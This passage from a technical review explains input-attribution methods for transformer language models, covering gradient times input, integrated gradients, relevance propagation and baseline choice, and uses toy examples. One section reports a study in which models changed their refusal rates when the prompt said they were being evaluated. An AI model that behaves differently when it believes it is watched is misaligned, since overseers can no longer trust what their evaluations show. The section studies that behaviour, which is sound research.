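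AT2 only partly supports the case for direct testing, because it replaces the gradient with a different estimate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on supplied documents and on models' written reasoning, not on system prompts or template tokens. AT2 also assumes that the effect of removing several pieces equals the sum of the effects of removing each one. In the toy model u × c, removing both tokens lowers the output by 6, but the separate effects add up to 12. An instruction that controls whether the content affects the output could therefore cause errors, even if the coefficients suit most prompts.

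### A test of clauses in a system prompt

Jonnalagadda (2026) tested prompt clauses directly in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, a study of 32,170 model responses. It examined whether models refuse more or fewer requests when the prompt suggests that someone is evaluating them. A note in the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the response, and that they would compare it with behaviour in normal use.

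One experiment tested six models with the full note, each claim alone, and a neutral prompt. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports 297 test prompts per condition. The full note lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 6.7 percentage points and raised Qwen3 235B's by 5.4 points. The other four models showed no clear change. An analyst who knew only that the note had influenced a model could not have predicted whether its refusal rate had risen or fallen.

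No single claim had a detectable effect on any model after correction for multiple tests. In the two models that responded to the full note, the three separate effects added up to roughly the full effect. Jonnalagadda says this is compatible with additive effects but does not prove them. The experiment had little power to detect the separate effects, which would average only about two percentage points each. If the refusal rate is around 30%, reliably detecting a difference that small takes more than 8,000 independent responses per condition, although using the same prompts in every condition reduces the number.

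Another experiment compared existing prompts that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had labelled as evaluations or as ordinary use. All six models refused more of the evaluation prompts, by 7.5 to 13.0 points, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. But the experiment didn't alter any prompts, and the two kinds also differed in topic, format and perhaps length, so the result doesn't identify which feature caused the extra refusals. Adding or removing a clause while keeping the rest of the prompt the same avoids this problem.

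The study calculated no attribution scores, so it cannot show whether the note would have scored highly. It does illustrate that direct tests have the practical advantage of not needing gradients. Outsiders can use three of the six models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only through an interface that provides no gradients, but they can still edit a prompt and count refusals.

### Unusual prompts and repeated instructions

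Defenders of attribution scores reply that deleting an instruction may leave a prompt unlike anything in the model's training, so a changed answer may reflect the strangeness of the prompt as well as the loss of the instruction. The small models that predicted text very badly without their start marker are an extreme case. In a milder case from the JoPA table, masking three random tokens of a general instruction reduced the response's average probability per token by 16%, so an ablation should be compared with a control of this kind. Removing a whole sentence usually leaves a more natural prompt than removing one word from it.

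Repeated instructions cause a different error. The running prompt mentions the two permitted answers in both the instruction and the question. Suppose the probability that the model uses one of them, called F earlier, depends on these sentences as follows:

| Prompt | F |
|---|---|
| instruction and question | 0.98 |
| instruction only | 0.97 |
| question only | 0.97 |
| neither | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out gives each of the two sentences an effect of 0.01, although removing both lowers F by 0.93. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B with field names and stopwords. Testing pairs solves the problem for two copies, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 12-sentence system prompt has 66 pairs and 4,096 subsets.

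Plain gradients, like single deletions, can miss the output's dependence on a repeated instruction. Suppose two copies of an instruction have the values a = 1 and b = 1, and the output is a + b, capped at 1. A small change to either copy has no effect, so gradient times input gives both a score of zero. Integrated gradients, which is a complete method, reveals the dependence. It starts from a baseline where both copies are zero and gives each a score of 0.5, which is a sensible division of the credit.

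### Deleting, rewording and reversing an instruction

The question "Did the instruction matter?" can mean several things, and testing each one requires a different edit to the prompt. Suppose the prompt in the running example also contains the sentence "Treat missed cases and false alarms as equally bad."

| Edit | New text | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| delete | none | whether the answer depends on the sentence being there |
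| reword | "Give missed cases and false alarms equal weight." | whether the wording matters when the meaning stays the same |
| reverse | "Treat missed cases as much worse than false alarms." | whether the model responds to the meaning |
| replace | "This clinic is open from Monday to Friday." | whether any sentence in that place would have the same effect |

Deleting the sentence and reversing it can give different results without contradiction. If the model treats the two errors equally by default, deleting the sentence changes nothing, while reversing it may change many diagnoses. The deletion shows that the original sentence was unnecessary, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores such sentences. A large effect from the reversed sentence also doesn't prove that the original sentence caused the original diagnosis.

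Rewording an instruction can matter as much as changing its meaning. In the diabetes study by Liu and colleagues, one paraphrase of the instruction reversed the effect that a higher cost of missed cases had on the model. A test with a single wording would not have shown this.

An attribution method gives the sentence one score for a chosen target, and that score cannot match the effects of all four edits unless those effects are equal. Anyone checking a score against the model's behaviour therefore has to decide first which edit's effect it should predict.

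## What gradient times input measures inside a transformer

The four views disagree partly because they interpret a score differently. If a score of 6 on "Answer HIGH or LOW" were a portion of the logit of "HIGH", a large score would mean a large contribution. Gradient times input scores did not have this meaning even in the toy model u × c. In a transformer they measure something different still, and researchers have modified the method so that the scores add up to the output.

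### The effect of scaling an embedding

Suppose an analyst multiplies one token's embedding by a number α and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. At α = 1 nothing has changed. By the chain rule, the rate at which the target S changes with α at that point is

dS/dα = xᵢ · gᵢ

which is exactly gradient times input. A score of 6 therefore means that making the embedding 1% longer raises the target by about 0.06.

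If the analyst scales all the embeddings together, the rate is the sum of all the scores. Whether this sum matches the output depends on how the model responds to scaling, as three small models show:

| Model | Effect of doubling both inputs | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| f = u + c | output doubles | equal to the output |
| f = u × c | output quadruples | twice the output |
| f = u ÷ c | output stays the same | zero |

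In general, if multiplying all inputs by α multiplies the output by αᵏ, the scores add up to k times the output. Conservation holds only when k is 1 or the output is zero. The division in the last row matters most because transformers repeatedly divide vectors by their own size.

### What normalisation does to the score

In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, every attention and feed-forward step first normalises the vectors it reads. Llama divides each vector by the root mean square of its components, so doubling the vector's length leaves the normalised version unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.

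When a model uses a vector only in normalised form, gradient times input gives it a score of zero, however much the output depends on it. For example, the embedding (3, 4) has length 5, so normalising it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If the target is the first component, 0.6, the gradient is (0.128, −0.096) and the score is 3 × 0.128 − 4 × 0.096 = 0. Yet replacing the embedding with (5, 0) would raise the target to 1. The gradient norm is nonzero here, so it would show that the target depends on the token.

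The same fact appears in work on other questions. *Observable Propagation* (2023) gives a formula for the gradient of LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, in which one factor removes the gradient's component along the input vector. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) proves the equivalent for a model's weights. If the training loss does not depend on the scale of a weight matrix, the gradient with respect to that matrix is perpendicular to it.

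Each step in a real transformer adds its result to its input vector instead of replacing it, so the scores are not all zero. This is called a residual connection. Its consequences for gradient times input are derived here from the architecture, not from experiments.

Let x be a token's embedding and a the vector that the first attention step adds at the same position. Attention receives normalised embeddings, so scaling x by a positive factor α leaves a unchanged. The next step normalises the sum αx + a, so α affects that step only through the sum's direction. Gradient times input therefore measures how the output responds when the embedding gains weight relative to what the layers add.

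For example, let a token's embedding x be (1, 0), let the attention output a be (0, 1), and let the target be ten times the second component of their normalised sum, which is 7.07. Since x has no second component, this value comes entirely from a, which the attention step may have computed from the same token. The token still gets a score of −3.54, because a longer x turns the sum away from a. If x is (0.1, 0) and a is unchanged, the target is 9.95 and the score is about −0.1. An analyst who read these scores as contributions would conclude that the token opposed the output in the first case and hardly mattered in the second.

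The argument extends to the whole prompt. If all the embeddings and all the vectors that the layers add grow by the same factor, every normalised vector stays the same, and so does the target. The two effects must therefore cancel:

sum of gradient times input over all tokens = −(rate at which the target changes as everything the layers add is scaled up)

This holds for models that normalise before every step, including the final calculation of the logits, if we ignore ε. The total can therefore be negative for an answer that depends heavily on the layers' computations, even when its logit is large and positive. Attribution shares don't show this because they use absolute values, so a share of 30% is not 30% of the logit.

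The derivation also shows that the score excludes whatever the first attention step copies from "148" to later positions, because that information does not depend on the length of the embedding of "148". Scaling the embedding can affect later steps only through the vector that remains at the token's own position. The details differ in BERT, which normalises after each step instead of before it.

### Where the scores stop adding up

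Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, looked for the components that break conservation. They applied gradient times input at the entrance and exit of each component and compared the totals. If the totals matched for every component, the embeddings' scores would add up to the output, but the totals differed for two components.

For LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before dividing, they proved that

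sum of scores before = (1 − Var ÷ (ε + Var)) × sum of scores after

where Var is the variance of the numbers it normalises. With Var = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the factor is about 0.00001, so a total of 6 after the step becomes 0.00006 before it. Residual connections carry part of the total around the normalisation, which is why the embeddings still receive substantial scores. But almost none of the total that enters an attention or feed-forward step from above comes out below its normalisation.

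Attention fails for a different reason. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, and the tokens determine both the weights and the vectors. As in the toy model u × c, gradient times input credits both factors:

sum of scores before = sum of scores after + 2 × (sum over positions of Cov(q, x) · ∂f/∂y)

Here q stands for the match scores that softmax turns into attention weights, x for the vectors that the head averages, y for the head's output at a position and f for the model's output. The extra term is positive when the head attends most to the vectors that raise the model's output, which makes the total of the attribution scores too high. The total is too low when the head attends most to vectors that lower the output.

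An invented attention head in which each input is a single number shows the size of the effect. One fact about the patient has the value 1 and supports "HIGH", another has the value −1 and supports "LOW", and an instruction has the value 1. Each fact's match score is its value times the instruction's value. Softmax turns the match scores of 1 and −1 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Gradient times input attributes 1.09 to the first fact, 0.09 to the second and 0.42 to the instruction, for a total of 1.60, which is more than twice the output.

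### Holding weights constant

To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants when calculating the gradient. This changes only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. In the invented head, the facts now score 0.88 and −0.12, the instruction scores 0, and the total is 0.76, as conservation requires.

They checked conservation on two transformers, one that classifies film reviews and one that recognises handwritten digits converted into graphs. With the remedy, the scores added up to nearly the output. They attribute the small gaps to biases, which are constants in the model that belong to no input. With plain gradient times input, the totals for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. The derivation above allows such opposite signs, but the paper did not test whether it explains this result.

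They also tested whether the new scores identify important words. They started with a text containing only "unknown word" tokens, restored the real tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that the top-ranked tokens restored the prediction sooner.

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
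|---|---|---|---|
| random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| constant normalising factor | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from holding the normalising factor constant. Holding only the attention weights constant helped a little on two of these datasets and hurt on the long reviews. Constant attention weights mattered more in a second test, in which the researchers removed the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first and measured how much the output changed. On the short reviews, the error fell from 2.10 to 1.78 with a constant normalising factor, and to 1.56 when the attention weights were also constant. The models tested were classifiers initialised from BERT, so the results do not directly cover chat models.

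### Relevance propagation and AttnLRP

The remedy is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides relevance at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 4 and 2 to a neuron's value of 6, they receive two thirds and one third of its relevance. This rule conserves total relevance from layer to layer, except for the share assigned to the biases.

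Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the relevance propagation rules used for transformers are equivalent to gradient times input on a modified model. The modifications change only the gradients and leave every value in the forward pass the same. The practical choice is therefore which parts of the model to modify.

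Products are the difficult case, because the proportional rule doesn't determine how to divide the result between two factors that the model multiplies. Ali and colleagues give everything to the vector that the head reads and nothing to the attention weight. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half to each. The half that belongs to the weights then passes back through softmax to the match scores:

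relevance of match score *i* = zᵢ × (Rᵢ − pᵢ × sum of all R)

Here zᵢ is the match score, pᵢ is the attention weight and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight. AttnLRP then splits each match score's relevance equally between the attending position and the position it attends to. It keeps the constant factor for normalisation.

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance among the tokens. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output cannot be attributed to any input. When they tried two rules that force conservation at this step, the scores in one example grew to around 10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise, so conservation alone is evidently not enough to make an explanation useful.

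Their main test removed tokens from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means the scores separate important tokens from unimportant ones better. For Llama 2 7B, the results were:

| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 |
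| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Arras and colleagues used a task with a known answer: the subject of a verb should score highest. They took Wikipedia sentences cut off before the verb and explained the model's preference for its singular or plural form, a contrastive target. Every sentence has a distracting noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The table gives the average reciprocal rank of the subject. BERT's input also included the text after the verb.

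| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| constant attention weights | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Plain gradient times input is no better than chance on GPT-2 and only slightly better on Llama. We would expect such weak results if normalisation removes much of the signal, and they may also help explain why relevance propagation improved instruction following so much more than gradient times input in the experiments by Komorowski and colleagues. Of the two modified versions, AttnLRP is better on Llama but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the architectures have similar components.

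The choice of rule also affects the scores of template tokens. Achtibat and colleagues give an example using a question about how high the 1922 Everest expedition climbed. Holding attention weights constant gave the start-of-text marker a strong score, while AttnLRP gave the strongest score to the correct figure in the text. ALTI-Logit, which also holds attention weights constant, gave the start marker high importance in example heatmaps by Arras and colleagues. A handful of heatmaps can't establish a general pattern, but they are a reason to try a second rule before attributing a large score on a start marker to the model.

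According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions of relevance propagation overlook the positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order. This omission breaks conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to a token's position rather than its content.

High scores near the start of a prompt can also be correct. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applied relevance propagation to models that identify cell types, some of them adapted from the language models Pythia and Gemma 2. The prompts for those models list a cell's genes from most to least active. Relevance concentrated at the earliest positions, most strongly in the model based on Gemma 2. The researchers did not conclude that the models rely on position, because the most active genes may also be the most informative.

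### Scores that depend on the order of multiplication

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a flaw in the rule that divides a product equally. Suppose a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. A programmer can write this calculation in two ways, and AttnLRP gives different scores for each:

| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
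|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first version, the last multiplication assigns 12 to the number 4 and 12 to the product 2 × 3, and the product's 12 is then split into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. The brackets do not change the output or the effect of removing a number, since setting any of the three to zero lowers the output by 24. Gradient times input gives each number 24 in both versions. These scores add up to 72, which violates conservation, but they do not depend on where the code places the brackets.

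To test whether this matters beyond arithmetic, You and colleagues built two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores, so neither set predicted the effect of removing a pixel. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this particular regrouping. The experiment shows that AttnLRP scores can depend on how the code orders the multiplications, but it doesn't measure how much this distorts scores in a chat model.

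In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead define a rule for each elementary operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, so their software can process many architectures without custom code. The software follows the operations as the programmer wrote them, so the objection about grouping would apply wherever it uses the equal split.

You and colleagues also raise two objections to the softmax rule. The first is that when all match scores are equal, relevance propagation spreads relevance evenly over tokens that may have no effect. This applies better to rules that force conservation than to AttnLRP, whose formula gives no relevance to a match score of zero. The second, stronger objection is that the rule relies on the effect of small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removal. If three match scores are all 10, each token gets a third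 of the attention. Lowering one score to zero cuts that token's weight to about 0.00002 and raises the other two to a half, a jump that a local approximation cannot capture.

In tests on BERT models trained to classify film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out scores on short reviews was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 with constant attention weights. On long reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 with constant weights. The gains from constant weights came mainly from the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones.

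These results conflict less with those of Achtibat and colleagues than they seem to. Correlation with leave-one-out depends on the size of each token's individual effect, whereas the removal curves depend on how the tokens are ranked and on removing many together. On the short reviews, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on You and colleagues' own removal curves (0.83 against 0.79) despite its much lower correlation. The models also differ. No study here tested these rules on long chat prompts with system instructions, so an analyst cannot assume that the best rule for BERT or for short Wikipedia sentences is also best for the running prompt.

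### Instructions that work by steering attention

An instruction can influence an answer through an attention head in two ways. The head may copy information from the instruction, such as the word "HIGH" from "Answer HIGH or LOW". The instruction may also change which other tokens the head attends to. For example, "Classify the patient's risk of diabetes" could direct attention to the glucose reading. Attribution rules differ greatly in how they treat this second kind of influence.

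In the invented head, the instruction only affects how much attention each fact gets. If its value is set to zero, both facts get equal attention and their contributions cancel, so the output falls from 0.76 to 0. The table compares each token's scores with the effect of setting its value to zero.

| Token | Effect of setting it to zero | Gradient times input | Constant attention weights | AttnLRP |
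|---|---|---|---|---|
| fact supporting "HIGH" | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| fact supporting "LOW" | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| instruction | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.10 |
| total, before rounding | 1.82 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

With constant attention weights, the instruction gets a score of zero although the whole output depends on it. The scores explain which facts make up the head's output, given where it attended, but not why it attended there. AttnLRP keeps a small part of the steering effect, because half of the relevance first goes to the facts, and the instruction then receives only half of what the match scores receive.

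Plain gradient times input comes closest to the removal effects here, even though its total is more than twice the output. However, this head has no normalisation, the step that degraded attributions most in Ali and colleagues' experiments. One option is to hold only the normalising factor constant, which keeps the steering route in the gradient. In their restoration test, this did almost as well as holding the attention weights constant too.

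In a full model, holding attention weights constant rarely reduces an instruction's score to exactly zero, because heads also copy information from the instruction. The score includes that copied information but omits the instruction's effect on where heads attend. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an analyst can safely delete the instruction, and comparing the scores of an instruction and a fact favours the fact if the instruction mainly directs attention.

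Rezaei Jafari and colleagues demonstrate a related problem with giving each token one number. They split the relevance of marker genes shared by two cell types into a part from those genes alone and a part from their interactions with the rest of the prompt. Nearly all the relevance came from the interactions. The same may be true of a gating instruction such as "Classify the patient's risk of diabetes".

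The choice of rule interacts with the choice of target. A contrastive target cancels the scores of format instructions but keeps those of gating instructions. If a gating instruction works by steering attention, treating attention weights as constant removes its score too. An analyst who uses both the contrastive target and this rule could see both kinds of instruction disappear from the heatmap and conclude that only the patient's details matter, even though changing the gating instruction would change the diagnosis.

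## How the choice of baseline changes the score of an instruction

How much the glucose reading "148" contributed to the answer "HIGH" depends on whether it is compared with no reading, an average reading or a reading of 90. The alternatives to an instruction differ even more, because without the instruction the model may not classify the patient at all. Integrated gradients requires the analyst to choose a baseline, the reference input that represents a token's absence. This choice can shift all the credit from the instruction to the content, or the reverse.

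### Averaging gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to fix a weakness of plain gradients, which can be zero for a feature that matters. Their method draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient along it:

integrated gradients of token *i* = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

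Here gᵢ is the gradient of the target S with respect to the embedding of token *i*, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. All the embeddings move together. At each small step, the gradients show how much each token's movement changes the target. The steps together cover the whole change, so the method has the conservation property:

sum of the scores of all tokens = S(x) − S(x′)

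Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is too far off. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 points.

If the baseline is zero and the gradient is calculated only at the input itself, the integrated gradients formula reduces to xᵢ · gᵢ, which is gradient times input. In this sense, gradient times input has an implicit zero baseline. The two methods agree when the target is a linear function of the embeddings, but otherwise their scores can differ greatly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the example f = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.99. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 0.99, but gradient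 times input gives only 0.03 because the curve is almost flat at x = 1.

### Three baselines for one instruction

In the toy model f = u × c, the instruction is u = 2, the content is c = 3 and the output is 6. Gradient times input gave each of them a score of 6. Integrated gradients gives different scores for each of these baselines:

| Baseline (u, c) | What the baseline keeps | Score of the instruction | Score of the content |
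|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | nothing | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | the instruction | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | the content | 6 | 0 |

From (0, 0), the gradient for u is the current value of c, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the instruction scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for c averages 1, so the content scores 3 × 1 = 3. From (2, 0), u does not change, so the instruction scores zero. The gradient for c stays at 2, so the content scores 3 × 2 = 6. In the third row, the instruction scores 6 and the content scores zero. The scores add up to 6 every time because the output is zero at all three baselines.

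All the rows are correct. The second measures the effect of the content, given the instruction, which is useful to a doctor asking why the model judged this patient to be at high risk. The third measures the effect of the instruction, given the content, which is useful to a developer deciding whether to keep the instruction.

Analysts who filter out the instruction's score are often trying to answer the doctor's question, but filtering gives a different number. With the baseline (0, 0), dropping the instruction's score leaves 3 for the content, even though the content accounts for the whole output of 6 when the instruction is in place. Keeping the instruction in the baseline makes the exclusion explicit and gives the content a score of 6. The instruction then scores zero because of the choice of baseline, so the zero is not evidence that the instruction had no effect.

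The baseline can also change a score's sign. Suppose the baseline keeps the instruction but replaces the content, a glucose reading, with another patient's. If that patient is healthier, with c = 1, the original content scores 4, which supports "HIGH". If that patient is sicker, with c = 4, the same content scores −2, which opposes "HIGH".

Even with the baseline fixed at (0, 0), the scores depend on the path from the baseline to the input. If the analyst first moves u from 0 to 2 and then c from 0 to 3, the content gets all 6 points. If c moves first, the instruction gets them all. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that have the same value and play interchangeable roles. That is a good reason to use the straight line by default, but an instruction and a glucose reading are rarely interchangeable in this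 way.

### Holding part of the input fixed

Analysts kept part of the input in the baseline before chat models existed. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta et al., 2018) studied models that answer questions about images, tables and passages. To measure the influence of the question's words alone, it used a baseline that replaced every word of the question with a padding embedding but kept the image, table or passage.

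One image model correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. Replacing "symmetrical" with "spherical" did not change the answer, as expected from the low score of "symmetrical".

Across many questions, the highest scores often fell on generic words such as "what", "how" and "many", which reflected a real weakness in the model. Adding "in not a lot of words" to the questions lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%, while adding "answer this", whose words had low scores, lowered it only to 55.7%.

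Mudrakarta and colleagues left out cases where the image model gave the same answer to the empty question as to the full one, because the scores would not be informative there. These cases were probably common, since the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when every question was empty. Their scores therefore describe only cases where the question changed the answer. An analyst who makes a similar exclusion should report how often the baseline produces the same answer.

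In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline with every embedding set to zero except those of the start and end markers. The equivalent for the running prompt is to keep the template tokens in the baseline. The scores then explain the difference between two correctly formatted prompts, without mixing in the effect of the chat format.

### What can stand in for a missing token

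For the tokens that do change, the analyst needs a substitute. The table lists the common choices.

| Baseline | Substitute for each token | Main difficulty with a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| zero | a vector of zeros | no real token has this embedding |
| padding | the token that software adds to make texts equally long | the model may never have learned to read it as absence |
| mask | the token that hides words during some models' training | most chat models have no such token |
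| average | the mean of many embeddings | the mean may not resemble any word |
| replacement text | a token from another real prompt | the scores depend on the chosen text |

The original argument for a zero baseline is that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of zeros represents the least important word possible. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that a zero vector is not a valid text input but found that it worked well. They also wanted a baseline to produce an output near zero and to carry no signal of its own.

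Their text models were a convolutional classifier and an LSTM. The argument is weaker for a transformer that normalises each embedding before processing it, because normalisation removes most of the information about length. Suppose an embedding's components have a typical size of 1 and the constant ε in the normalisation step is 0.00001. The normalised vector then reaches 95% of its full length after 1% of the path from zero. A calculation with 100 evenly spaced points would capture only about a tenth of the change in length, because nearly all of it happens before or around the first point. The change is more spread out if real embeddings are smaller. The check on the total is especially important here because evenly spaced points can miss most of the change.

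Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for the mask token over padding. The padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a meaningful word. The mask token replaced random words when models such as BERT were trained, so ideally it is as close to one word as to any other. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, although they suspect that training does alter the padding embedding. They measured a model's output at each baseline for different input lengths:

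| Maximum length in tokens | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.07 |

The mask baseline comes much closer to zero for all but the shortest input. This test does not transfer well to the logit of "HIGH" in a chat model, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Zero has a clearer meaning for a contrastive target such as the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW", where it means that the model gives both answers the same probability.

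Enguehard tested whether the choice of baseline token affects how well the scores identify important words. The table shows how far the predicted probability fell when the top-scoring 20% of tokens in short film reviews were hidden. A larger fall means the top-scoring tokens mattered more to the prediction. Sequential integrated gradients is Enguehard's own variant.

| Model | Integrated gradients, padding | Integrated gradients, mask | Sequential variant, padding | Sequential variant, mask |
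|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Changing the baseline token from padding to mask greatly improved ordinary integrated gradients but made little difference to the sequential variant. That variant moves one token at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and keeps the others at their real values. Enguehard chose this approach because moving every word at once can create sentences with no clear meaning.

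By the conservation property, a token's sequential score before rescaling is S(x) minus the value of S when the baseline token replaces only that token. This is a leave-one-out score that replaces the token instead of deleting it. An analyst could get the same ranking by running the model once per token, without computing gradients. The variant also has the weaknesses of leave-one-out, including low scores for repeated instructions.

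Sinha Roy and Kundu still move all the words but bend the path so that it passes close to real words. On DistilBERT and the same film reviews, the probability fell by 0.389 with this method, compared with 0.248 with ordinary integrated gradients. The 0.248 nearly matches Enguehard's result with padding, but Enguehard got 0.445 with the mask token and a straight path. The gain may therefore come mostly from the mask token, though these results come from two separate studies.

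All these results come from BERT and related models, which learned to fill in masked words. For GPT-type models, which have no mask token, Enguehard recommends a padding baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zero, but neither study tested this advice.

An average baseline avoids special tokens. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used one when they compared each feature's activity with its average. However, the average of the embeddings for "148", "90" and "120" may not behave like the embedding of a typical glucose reading. An alternative that takes more computation is to calculate the scores against many real references, such as other patients' records, and average the scores instead of the embeddings. Sarpong and Commey report that switching from a zero to a mean baseline can reverse the sign of most features' scores.

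### A model trained to recognise missing words

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary autoregressive models have no suitable baseline. These models learn to predict the next token from intact text, so their training doesn't teach them to treat a zero vector or a padding token as "no information at this position". The output at such a baseline may show only how the model reacts to an unfamiliar input.

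Madsen and colleagues' remedy is to change the training. They built Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. During training, they replaced a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learned to restore them. This taught the model to work with missing words, and they use the mask embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients.

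The argument about training is plausible, but it covers only the two ends of the path. Madsen and colleagues say that the path consists of states the model was trained on, but Steerling-8B was trained with either the mask token or a real token at each position, never an embedding between them. Their four interpretability metrics concern the human-readable concepts that the model uses internally, so they do not show whether its input scores are more accurate than those of an ordinary model.

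The researchers recommend Steerling-8B, a model they built at the company Guide Labs. They report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Someone who has to explain an existing chat model can seldom switch to Steerling-8B. Fine-tuning the existing model on text with masked words is cheaper, but Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from it, and the explanations would then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

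### Another prompt as the baseline

Using replacement text as the baseline doesn't require special training of the model, because both ends of the path are ordinary prompts. For the running prompt, the baseline could be the same prompt with a glucose reading of 90. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens, since the method subtracts their embeddings position by position.

If the baseline prompt has a reading of 90, "148" is the only token that differs, so it receives the whole change in the target. In the earlier invented figures, that change is 1.0 for the log-probability of "HIGH" and 2.2 for the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW". The instruction scores zero under either target.

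The baseline could instead keep the glucose reading and replace the instruction and question with neutral text. If this has the same effect as deleting them, the log-odds do not change. The scores of the replaced tokens must then sum to zero for that target, but individual tokens may still have large positive or negative scores.

Researchers use paired prompts to study the inside of language models through activation patching. They run the model on the original prompt but replace one internal activation with its value from the reference prompt, then measure how the output changes. This tests the activation's effect directly, but it takes one run per activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

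Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect of replacing activation n = (n in the reference prompt − n in the original prompt) · ∂S/∂n

Attribution patching computes the gradient on the original prompt. If the patched activation is a token's embedding and the reference is zero, the result is gradient times input with the sign reversed, because it estimates the effect of removing the token. Attribution patching is therefore a version of gradient times input in which the analyst chooses the baseline.

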